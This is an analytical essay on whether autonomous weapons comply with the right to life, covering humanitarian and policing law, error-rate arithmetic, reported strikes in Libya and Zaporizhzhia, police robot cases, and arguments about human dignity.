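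| Precaution | Take all feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | Whether it knows enough to fire, whether another moment or angle would be safer, and whether anything has changed since launch |

In war, proportionality protects the civilians around enemy soldiers, but an army may use overwhelming force against the soldiers themselves. This differs from self-defence, where proportionality limits a defender to the force that the threat requires.

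These duties fall on the people who plan and carry out attacks, so a weapon doesn't have to make every judgement itself. *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* (Shany, 2024) describes an American missile programmed to find and attack enemy air defences. A commander who fires one at a radar on an empty hill has already judged that the target is military and that no civilians are nearby, and the missile arrives before much can change. If the commander instead sends a drone to spend all day searching a city for fighters, the machine has to make almost all of those judgements.

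### The argument that machines would break the rules

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, expects autonomous weapons to fail these tests. Fighters in modern wars often wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians may depend on recognising their intentions. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would miss subtle signs in people's behaviour because it has no emotions and little understanding of local culture. The group also argues that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes human judgement, and that engineers can't prepare a machine for every situation in a battle.

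The organisation draws some of its evidence from existing decision-support systems. Some of these systems locate a target by mobile phone, but data from phone masts give only a rough position and don't show who is carrying the phone. Others search a population for people who resemble known members of an armed group. An autonomous weapon would rely on the same methods, with nobody to question the result before it fired.

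Better data could reduce some of these faults, but Human Rights Watch considers it implausible that machines could ever do what the right to life requires. It bases this prediction on its view of what human judgement involves, rather than on error rates for machines and soldiers.

Its argument also fits some kinds of fighting better than others. In a 2021 publication that Shany quotes, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic wrote that identifying a combatant may mean interpreting tone of voice, facial expressions or body language. A soldier at a checkpoint can do that, but a gunner firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away or a pilot bombing from high altitude can't. If a machine replaced the gunner or the pilot, civilians would lose little protection of this kind.

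### Compared with which soldiers?

Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was a member of the Human Rights Committee when it adopted its general comment on the right to life. He accepts that autonomous weapons may make legal mistakes in complex battles because AI systems have trouble understanding their surroundings and responding to unforeseen events. He also seriously doubts whether an algorithm can weigh military advantage against civilian harm.

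But soldiers make mistakes too, especially when surprised, and some break the law on purpose. Shany argues that the fair comparison is therefore between a machine and a human being with ordinary biases and weaknesses. He adds that people, too, struggle to apply proportionality consistently.

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how human judgement can fail in practice. Operators followed a white car for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and what they took for explosives were probably containers of water. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The operators had time, live video and a human ability to interpret behaviour, but they fitted what they saw to what they already suspected.

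People who expect machines to comply with the law better than soldiers usually start with the emotions that machines lack. Ali and Ramamurthy (2025) report in *Humanity at the Crossroads* that supporters argue autonomous weapons would not act out of fear or anger, would never get tired or bored, and would have no instinct for self-preservation, which can make a soldier shoot first. Ali and Ramamurthy are not persuaded, and call for a ban on using these weapons against people.

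There is some evidence that soldiers' emotions affect how they treat civilians. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were more likely to report it. The survey doesn't show how often angry soldiers killed people unlawfully, or that a machine would have identified targets more accurately.

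Shany suggests that armies could give machines stricter rules than they could reasonably give soldiers. It would be hard to order a soldier to wait until an enemy had fired, because the soldier might die, but a robot could "shoot second" because losing it would cost only money. Armies could also require the robot to check each target twice, to attack only when it predicts no civilian casualties, or to hold fire unless its estimated chance of error is very low. He cites an argument that states might be legally obliged to use autonomous weapons if they proved better at protecting civilians.

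These benefits depend on what commanders choose. The law lets soldiers attack enemy fighters who haven't fired, and an army that always waited to be shot at would give up surprise. Some weapons, such as a drone that searches for parked vehicles and explodes on impact, could hardly wait for the enemy to fire first. An army that buys robots to win battles may therefore set them to fire as early as the law allows, or even earlier.

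Shany expects machines to eventually make better-informed, faster and more accurate decisions than soldiers, and compares this with driving. Waymo's record gives the comparison some support. But unlike other drivers, an enemy will try to fool the machine by disguising its vehicles and dressing its fighters as civilians. Ali and Ramamurthy mention that an enemy might also corrupt a weapon's data or manipulate its software. Engineers also learn about most serious car crashes within hours, but an army may never find out whether the people it killed in a distant building were fighters. Without that information, it can't correct the weapon or measure how often the weapon is wrong.

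### Would anyone show mercy?

Another objection in Shany's article is that machines can't show compassion. A soldier may spare someone they could lawfully kill, because the killing would be cruel or pointless. Ali and Ramamurthy report the critics' example of an enemy who is asleep or taking a shower. Many soldiers would hold their fire, but a machine would attack if its rules allowed it.

Sleeping soldiers are generally lawful targets, so this loss of restraint would cause more deaths but not necessarily more unlawful ones. The objection is therefore more about the number of deaths than about whether they are arbitrary, at least if humanitarian law decides what is arbitrary. The Human Rights Committee mentions compassion in its paragraph on autonomous weapons, which suggests that it thought compassion mattered to the right to life itself. But Human Rights Watch accepts that the right doesn't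 require compassion as such, and argues that compassion helps people comply with it.

Compassion matters more clearly when an order is illegal. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between some of the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians, and helped to fly the civilians to safety. A machine might not have joined in the massacre out of rage or fear. But if a commander had programmed it to kill everyone in the village, it would not have disobeyed, unless engineers had built in limits that the commander couldn't remove.

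So the effect depends partly on where unlawful killings come from. If most come from panicking or vengeful soldiers whose commanders want them to obey the law, machines could reduce them. If most come from commanders who want civilians dead, machines would remove people who might refuse, and could make such orders easier to carry out. (Whether it is wrong to let any machine decide to kill, however well it behaves, is a separate question about dignity and responsibility.)

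### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong targets

A weapon that performs very well in tests can still attack mostly the wrong people when lawful targets are rare among the people it scans.

In an invented example, a drone scans 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are lawful targets. It detects 95 per cent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else.

- Of the 100 lawful targets, it flags 95.
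- Of the other 9,900 people, it flags 198.
- It therefore flags 293 people, and 198 of them, or 68 per cent, are not lawful targets.

The reason is that 2 per cent of a very large group can be more people than 95 per cent of a small one. If b is the share of lawful targets among the people scanned, d is the share of them that the system detects, and f is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then:

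Share of flagged people who are not lawful targets = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

If half of the 10,000 people were lawful targets, the same drone would correctly flag 4,750 people and wrongly flag 100, so about 2 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A manufacturer who says that a system is "98 per cent accurate" hasn't given enough information to tell these situations apart. To bring the share of wrong flags down to 10 per cent in the original town, the drone would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in every 940 people who were not lawful targets. The error rate of about 10 per cent that Israeli officers attributed to Lavender was also a share of wrong flags, because it described the names the program had already picked out.

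The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, but they seldom examine 10,000 strangers and shoot everyone who looks suspicious. Suppose a patrol follows good intelligence to a compound that contains 40 fighters and 60 civilians. The soldiers are less accurate than the drone. They recognise 80 per cent of the fighters and mistake 5 per cent of the civilians for fighters, so they would pick out 32 fighters and 3 civilians, and about 9 per cent of their targets would be wrong. At the same compound, about 3 per cent of the drone's targets would be wrong, but in the town the share would be far higher than either figure.

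The drone recognises fighters equally well in both places, but it has more autonomy in the town, where its commanders let it search a much larger population without first narrowing down where the fighters are. Limits on area and time could therefore prevent more wrongful deaths than a modest improvement in the software would. A shoot-second rule could also help a great deal, since hardly any of the 198 people would open fire. But it would also spare lawful targets who never fired, and an army would have to accept that.

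If a second system with the same accuracy checked the 293 people, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 lawful targets but only about 4 of the 198 others. This holds only if the two systems' errors are independent, and the errors of similar AI systems often are not.

Humanitarian law judges an attack by what the people responsible reasonably believed at the time, so killing the 198 people may be lawful if it was an honest mistake made after proper checks. But a commander who knew that two thirds of the people the drone flagged would be the wrong ones could hardly claim an honest mistake, and launching it to attack everyone it flagged would be indiscriminate. A commander also could not escape responsibility by failing to ask how the drone performed in a crowded town, because the principle of precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify targets.

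### From landmines to Libya

The longest record of weapons that kill without a person choosing the victim comes from landmines. The *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by campaigners against the weapon, counted at least 5,757 people killed or injured in 2023 by mines and other explosives left behind by war. Civilians made up 84 per cent of those whose status was known. The total includes victims of unexploded shells and bombs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mines. Even so, it supports the view that weapons can be very dangerous to civilians when they can't tell civilians from soldiers and remain active for years. It is much weaker evidence about a drone that can recognise a tank and flies for half an hour.

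The best-known early case of a more sophisticated autonomous weapon is from Libya. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and other weapons had tracked down and attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar there in 2020. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon and wrote that such systems could attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself on a particular occasion, or that one had killed anybody. Shany calls the evidence of casualties from this attack anecdotal.

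There have been more reports from Ukraine, but until recently the evidence for them was hardly stronger. Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone called the V2U that could fly and select targets autonomously, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Both armies widely use drones with software that locks on to a target in the last part of the flight, but an operator normally chooses the target first, so these drones aren't autonomous weapons.

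### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The first detailed claim that a drone killed civilians after selecting its own target appeared in *The New York Times* on 24 August 2026. It concerned an attack on 6 July in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. The drone chose its exact target near the end of its flight, and its system had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

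Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article, lists the evidence that no pilot was in control. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also contained small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each and can run image-recognition software. Experts who examined the data on one computer said it held pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

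The code is the most important evidence, because it would show that the software could choose among objects at the end of the flight. Missing antennas and radio silence are strong evidence against ordinary remote control, but a drone could also fly silently to coordinates entered before launch. Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed its product, which proves that a capable computer was on board but not what it did.

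Accounts differ on where the code came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck the city, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukraine analysed computers from drones that had not exploded. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. If the code came from another drone, investigators would have inferred what the fatal drone did from the design of similar ones. This inference is reasonable, since the drones seem to have been of the same type, but it is weaker than direct proof.

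Most of the experts and officials involved were also Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian crimes. *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні* says Reuters could not independently verify the reports that Russia was using such drones. The same article describes reports that Ukrainian developers had also tested drones that searched for military targets without contact with an operator, some of them near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Meduza reports that, according to a former defence minister, Ukraine has been running tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

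It therefore seems likely, but not certain, that a drone that selected its own final target killed three civilians on 6 July. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

### Why officials appeared to disagree

On 25 August, the day after the article appeared, the United Nations and the Red Cross jointly appealed for rules on autonomous weapons. Neither organisation had confirmed any use on the battlefield, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, said that some armies already used fully autonomous weapons, such as anti-missile systems on warships, but that nobody was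 known to have used them against human targets. However, The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, as saying that autonomous weapons were already in use on battlefields.

On 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the previous month (The Straits Times, *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*). He called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. In November he again pressed for binding rules (Haberler, *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi*, 2026).

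Türk was almost certainly referring to the July attack, since the number of deaths matches and the newspaper had described it in August. He was repeating press reports, so his speech isn't separate confirmation. He also spoke of "drones" in the plural, which suggests something larger than the single explosion that investigators described.

Distinguishing between killing people and targeting them resolves most of the apparent contradiction. The joint appeal called programming a weapon to search for human beings a "moral red line", but the drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for a propane tank and could have killed three people without being programmed that way. The distinction matters for a treaty that bans weapons aimed at people, but it matters much less to the people near the tank, whose right to life is equally at stake.

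### Whose decision made the deaths unlawful?

A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and attacking one is unlawful unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that the drone's system had learned to recognise various civilian targets, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. If that is right, people chose which kinds of target the system would detect, and other people sent the drone where there was one. Even if this station had been supplying the Russian army's opponents, the operators would have had to consider how many civilians were likely to be there.

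The machine's own mistake seems to have been in its flying, since it hit a building on its way to the target. A human pilot with a good video link might have steered around the building, but could then have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. Nobody can tell from this one attack whether autonomy raised or lowered the number of deaths.

Autonomy did have an important effect on precaution. A drone without an antenna can't receive an order to stop. If a bus had pulled up at the station after launch, the operators could not have called off the attack, even if they had known about the bus. To comply with the duty of precaution, they would have had to make sure before launch that no such change was likely, which would be very hard at a petrol station in a city.

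Armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, so many piloted drones never reach their targets. A drone that needs no signal can still get through. Autonomy could therefore lead to more deaths because more attacks succeed, even if each successful attack distinguished civilians from combatants at least as well as before.

According to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, developers claim that self-targeting drones can find objects more precisely than a remote pilot, while critics expect more failures to distinguish civilians from combatants. Both could be right, since a drone might hit the exact centre of a propane tank every time and still fail to detect that the person filling a car beside it is a civilian.

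### What human pilots do

Drones with human pilots account for far more recorded unlawful killings than weapons that choose their own targets, because armies use so many more of them. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in and around Kherson, where drone attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians. The operators could watch their victims on live video. Topky.sk's *OSN varuje pred novou hrozbou vojen* cites figures from Türk's office showing that drone attacks killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May 2026. Those figures cover drones in general, and nothing suggests that most of the drones chose their own targets.

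These numbers can't show that human pilots are more dangerous per attack than autonomous drones, because nobody knows how many attacks autonomous drones have made. They do show that having a person watch a screen isn't enough to protect civilians. The pilots around Kherson could tell civilians from soldiers and attacked the civilians anyway. A machine with a well-tested rule against attacking civilians might have spared some of them, but an army that wanted to terrorise a city would have no reason to install the rule.

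The record so far is too small and uncertain to show whether autonomous weapons kill a larger share of their victims unlawfully than other weapons do. Investigators would need to know how many such weapons armies launched, what targets their operators had allowed, and who died, but armies keep most of this secret.

### Could cheap weapons make war likelier?

A weapon that was more careful than a soldier in every attack could still increase unlawful deaths if it led to more attacks or more wars. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers may die, and that risk would fall if machines did the fighting. In a joint appeal, the United Nations and the Red Cross warn against "weapon systems that make it easier to wage war", as Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'* (2026) reports. The claim is plausible, but the appeal gives no evidence for it.

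Part of the argument is about weapons without crews rather than weapons without human control. Ali and Ramamurthy compare the cost of an American soldier in Afghanistan, about $850,000 a year, with that of a TALON robot, about $230,000. But people operate the TALON remotely, so the comparison shows only that a government can save money by keeping soldiers off the battlefield. Autonomy would also let an army fight without a pilot for each machine. With 1,000 drones and 100 pilots, it could launch all the drones at once and keep using them while the enemy jammed its radios.

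The evidence from remotely piloted drones is mixed on whether keeping crews out of danger makes attacks more likely. From 2004 the United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, where it was unwilling to fight a ground war. Some of those strikes would probably not have happened if each had put a pilot at risk. But crewless aircraft can also make it easier to keep a crisis from escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then cancelled them, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it much harder to hold back if an American crew had died.

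Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), an experiment in which players responded less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. But in a war game that the RAND Corporation reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems contributed to unintended escalation. Games are only a rough guide to what governments would do, but these suggest that cheap machines could lead to more small attacks without necessarily causing more large wars, and that very fast machines could turn a small attack into a large war by accident.

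If autonomous weapons halved unlawful deaths per attack but led to three times as many attacks, unlawful deaths would rise by 50 per cent. If they replaced artillery barrages with the same number of precise attacks, deaths could fall sharply.

In the Human Rights Committee's view, a state that commits aggression violates the right to life under Article 6 whenever its aggression causes deaths. The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as aggression in March 2022. On the Committee's view, the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia were arbitrary simply because they resulted from that aggression, whether a pilot or a computer picked the propane tank. The same would apply to deaths in any invasion that a government launched because machines had made it easier, however accurately those machines chose their targets.

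## Could the police lawfully use a weapon that decides for itself?

Outside war, the right to life permits lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. This standard is stricter than the rules for war: a police officer may not shoot a murderer who is asleep, although a soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy. Whether a threat is imminent depends on what the person is doing at the time, so shooting can become unlawful as soon as the person puts down a gun. A police weapon that selected its own targets would have to meet this standard every time it fired.

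### The rules on police force

Two UN documents set out the main international rules. The General Assembly adopted the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials in 1979, and a UN congress on crime adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms in 1990. Neither is a treaty, but courts and human rights bodies use them to interpret the right to life. Together with the case law, they amount to three tests:

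- Necessity: officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use firearms only for a few purposes, mainly to protect someone from imminent death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means won't work. They may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.
- Proportionality: officers must use no more force than the threat requires, and cause as little injury as they can.
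- Precaution: commanders must plan and equip an operation so that officers are less likely to have to kill anyone.

The European Court of Human Rights developed the third test in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. But the car contained no bomb, and none of the three had a weapon or a detonator. Police later found the group's explosives in another car in Spain.

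The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reason, that they had to shoot to save lives, so the soldiers' own actions didn't breach Article 2. But the judges found, by ten votes to nine, that the operation as a whole breached it. The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border but let them into Gibraltar. They had also made too little allowance for mistakes in their intelligence and sent in soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

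A police force with an autonomous weapon would have difficulty relying on this reasoning. An honest and reasonable belief can excuse an officer's mistake, but software doesn't hold beliefs. A court would presumably ask what the people who set the weapon's rules had believed, and they would have set those rules in advance, without seeing the suspect. The case would then depend mostly on planning, the issue on which the British government lost in *McCann*.

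### A man who may be surrendering

Suppose a caller reports a man with a gun in a car park. When the police arrive, he is holding a dark object, and they shout at him to drop it. He turns towards them and starts to bend his knees. He may be putting the object on the ground or crouching to shoot.

| Test | What someone has to judge | What a machine could do | What it would find harder |
|---|---|---|---|
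| Necessity: threat | Is the object a gun, and is he about to use it? | Recognise a clearly visible gun and track where it points | Tell surrender from attack |
| Necessity: last resort | Would a warning, more time or moving back be enough? | Give a warning and wait | Calm him down |
| Proportionality | What is the least force that would end the danger? | Calculate who is in the line of fire | Weigh an uncertain threat against his life |
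| Precaution | Could better planning have avoided the confrontation? | Very little, because commanders must do this beforehand | |

*Shaking the Foundations* (Human Rights Watch, 2014) argues that a machine would be highly unlikely to pass these tests. An officer can pick up subtle signs of what the man intends, partly because the officer is human too. The man might also act differently in front of a robot, and his confusion could make him look threatening. In a submission to the UN, Human Rights Watch (2024) added that people would be less likely to surrender to a machine.

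Human Rights Watch also argued in 2014 that a robot would lack the ordinary human reluctance to kill. In support, it quotes a claim from Dave Grossman's *On Killing* that humans have an intense resistance to killing one another. The book relied partly on wartime research whose methods historians have challenged, so it is unclear how much this reluctance protects a suspect.

Some of the predictions have held up better than others. In 2014 the organisation saw little prospect of a robot that could "talk down" a threatening person. Language models can now hold fluent conversations, so a robot could ask the man what he was holding and respond to his answer, though that is still far from persuading an armed person in distress to give up. Companies also sell software that they claim can detect weapons on video, but Human Rights Watch warns that it may miss the context that shows whether somebody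 is dangerous.

Human officers get such situations wrong too. In London in 1999, police shot dead Harry Stanley, who was carrying a table leg in a plastic bag, after a caller reported that he had a shotgun. A camera couldn't have seen through the bag either. But software might be quicker to stop firing. If the man in the car park dropped the object, a machine could in principle cancel a shot within milliseconds, while an officer needs a few tenths of a second to react and may fire again in that time.

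A machine's share of wrong targets would also depend on where the police used it. As with the drone searching a town, most of the people a street-patrol robot flagged might be harmless, because so few passers-by are about to attack anybody. The share would be much lower if commanders sent the same robot only to confirmed sieges.

### Would it always be unlawful?

On 13 November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that police use of autonomous weapons is impermissible. According to *Volker Türk*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick, he argued that machines can't continuously assess, in context, whether force is necessary and whether less harmful means are available, so any force they used would be unlawful. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that he opposed both lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons in policing.

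Türk's statement goes further than the Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life, which sets a condition for autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. The Committee's *General comment No. 37* (2020), on peaceful assembly, contains an outright prohibition, but it is narrower than Türk's. According to Human Rights Watch, it says police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if those weapons can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. Neither Türk's statement nor the Committee's comments bind states.

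If Türk's conclusion rests only on what machines can't do, it will weaken as they improve. It would also be hard to explain why a machine's shot was unlawful if it was the only way to stop a gunman from killing a hostage. The word "always" makes more sense if the law requires a person to judge each use of force. On that view, even a well-aimed and necessary shot would be arbitrary, because no person had decided that this particular man had to be shot.

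Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, describe scholars who take the second view, arguing that human rights law requires an individual assessment of the circumstances, while programmers set an autonomous weapon's responses at least partly in advance. On this argument, people would have to take an active part in every use of force, which would rule out fully autonomous weapons.

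Gomes Beirão and Wouters think doubts about whether machines can judge necessity and proportionality arguably give states enough reason not to use fully autonomous weapons, at least while those doubts remain. They also warn that having a person on the loop may not be enough, because the law may require someone to approve each use of lethal force beforehand.

Weapons such as tasers, rubber bullets and tear gas are harder to classify. Police may use them against lesser threats, so a machine armed with them wouldn't always have to establish that someone's life was in danger before using them. But they sometimes kill, and Gomes Beirão and Wouters expect that states may be particularly willing to automate them because they seem less dangerous. If a bullet killed half the people it hit and an electric shock killed one in 1,000, then 500 shocks would cause as many deaths, on average, as one bullet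 that hit someone. A machine that used its taser on everyone who ignored an order could easily kill more people than a machine armed with a gun.

### Why treaty talks mostly leave policing out

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. These talks centre on international humanitarian law. As Gomes Beirão and Wouters explain, that law applies only in armed conflict, so new rules under it wouldn't cover police forces or private security companies. A state could accept a ban on a weapon in war and still supply the same weapon to its police.

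They consider this a serious gap because military equipment regularly reaches the police, who already use remote-controlled machines for bomb disposal, surveillance and border patrols. Human Rights Watch (2025) similarly complained to the governments' expert group that its draft text dealt with armed conflict, although police are also likely to use these weapons.

The talks have continued along similar lines. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international pact. Its president said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law could prohibit and which it could regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Police forces do have some specific guidance in a toolkit that Interpol and a UN research institute released in 2023. It generally advises against AI systems that act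 without human supervision, but it isn't binding.

### Can a robot afford to wait?

Police officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives. A robot has no life to defend, so it could approach the man in the car park and wait to see what he did. Nobody would die if he was holding a phone, and if he fired a gun at the robot, the police would lose expensive equipment. Shany's suggestion that a robot could "shoot second" therefore seems better suited to policing than to war, where an army that waits loses the advantage of surprise.

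But the argument gives little support for arming the robot. An attack on a machine doesn't by itself threaten anyone's life, so if the robot is the only thing in danger, it may not shoot to kill, even after the man has fired at it. The case for a gun depends on danger to other people, and then a hostage could die while the robot waits to be sure of the man's intentions.

The argument is no reason to prefer autonomy to remote control either. An officer who operates a robot from a van is just as safe and can wait just as long. Gomes Beirão and Wouters note that the case for protecting officers applies equally to both kinds of machine. They think the push for autonomy could come from a desire for efficiency and speed, since an autonomous robot can process information and respond faster than a remote operator.

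Speed could matter in a few cases. If a video link has a delay of a quarter of a second and the operator takes half a second to react, a remotely operated gun would fire at least three quarters of a second after a hostage-taker moved. An autonomous one might fire in a fraction of that time. An autonomous robot could also keep working if thick walls blocked its signal. However, if a machine fires before anyone can react, nobody has time to correct its mistake.

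In most confrontations, an unarmed robot could give police enough time to be patient. It could find its own way through a building, bring the man a phone to talk to a negotiator, or stand between him and a bystander. The robot would have fairly high autonomy in how it moves, but people would still make every decision about force.

### Armed robots that police have used

In the best-known cases, people controlled the robots. Gomes Beirão and Wouters cite one recorded killing by a police robot, in Dallas, Texas, in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot five police officers dead and taken cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police sent in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and detonated them beside him. Officers improvised the method, which no policy covered. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

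The robot made it easier to kill Johnson without exposing more officers, but it also made the legal question harder. He was heavily armed and had threatened to kill more people, which supports the claim that he remained an imminent threat. But police had him cornered, and a machine that could reach him safely might have given them other ways to end the siege. A court applying the test of last resort would have to ask whether police could have used the robot to deliver something less deadly.

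In November 2022, San Francisco's governing board voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme circumstances. Supporters argued that this could save officers' lives. The board reversed its decision a week later, after protests.

The Israeli army has used similar technology for crowd control in the occupied West Bank. In 2022 it installed turrets in Hebron and at the Al-Aroub refugee camp that can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps the turrets track a target, but soldiers operate them remotely. The tracking makes the system somewhat more autonomous than the Dallas robot, but it is still not an autonomous weapon.

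Far more people have died in Haiti, where a government task force began attacking criminal gangs with explosive drones in March 2025. That September, drones killed at least eight children in the Cité Soleil district of Port-au-Prince, according to press reports. Remote pilots reportedly flew the drones, so human control over each attack did not protect the children. In October, Türk said most of Haiti's drone strikes were probably unlawful under human rights law.

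## Is it a violation to let a machine decide to kill, even if fewer people die?

Suppose an army's soldiers would kill ten civilians while clearing a town, and its autonomous weapons would kill six. If only the death toll mattered, the army should send the weapons. Some philosophers and human rights lawyers disagree, some because they think a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity, and others because they think nobody could fairly be blamed for it.

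*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* gives two reasons for basing the case for a ban on principle. First, better technology might one day resolve objections about accuracy, but not the objection that only people should make life-and-death decisions. Second, an objection based only on harm to civilians implies that machines may freely kill soldiers.

### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, reported to the UN Human Rights Council as an independent expert. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey humanitarian law and save lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them, even against enemy fighters.

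His argument has roughly this form:

1. A killing respects the victim's dignity only if someone who can understand the value of a life decided on it.
2. A machine can't understand the value of a life.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, the machine makes that decision.
4. The killing therefore violates the victim's dignity, however few people such weapons kill overall.

Heyns supports the first step by arguing that a human should have to take responsibility for each life lost, and should stop to deliberate where that is feasible. Other writers appeal to Kant's idea that nobody should treat people as mere objects. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who hold that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity.

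Even if this is right, it shows only a moral wrong. A breach of the right to life also requires the killing to be arbitrary. According to Heyns, a 2012 article by the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human being to make the decision to use lethal force. On Asaro's view, any death that results from a machine's decision is therefore an arbitrary deprivation of life.

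The legal texts give this reading limited support. Heyns cites a Hague Convention rule that combatants must have a person commanding them, but a human officer could command a unit of robots. He also cites the Martens Clause, which applies "the principle of humanity" to armed conflict, but states disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon. The Human Rights Committee writes that the right to life includes enjoying "a life with dignity", though it applies this phrase mainly to living conditions such as access to food and shelter. Asaro's view is therefore a proposal about how to read the law, and no international court has adopted it.

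Heyns also draws an analogy with courts. Societies let machines call the lines in sports but not decide court cases, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. The analogy works better for policing, where officers must judge what a particular suspect is doing, than for war. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier for being an enemy soldier, without anything like a hearing.

### Bombs, hatred and the victim's choice

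Like an autonomous weapon, a bomb doesn't understand the value of a life. The usual reply is that the person who dropped it does, but a gunner who shells a map reference may have no idea who is there, and nobody chooses the victim of a landmine. *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that is shared by all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always offensive to dignity.

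Heyns accepts the comparison with mines and says that concern about giving machines power over life and death was among the reasons for banning them. His position is consistent, but it means the objection isn't specific to AI.

Sorting people is the most promising candidate for the missing feature. A gunner picks a place, whereas a drone that searches a crowd for fighters uses facts about each person to decide whom to kill. The objection then applies to weapons that search for people but not to those that search for radars. It also seems not to apply to the strike in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was apparently looking for a propane tank.

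Human killers often show their victims no respect. The drone pilots around Kherson watched civilians on live video and attacked them anyway. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably acts on his decisions. He says decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists.

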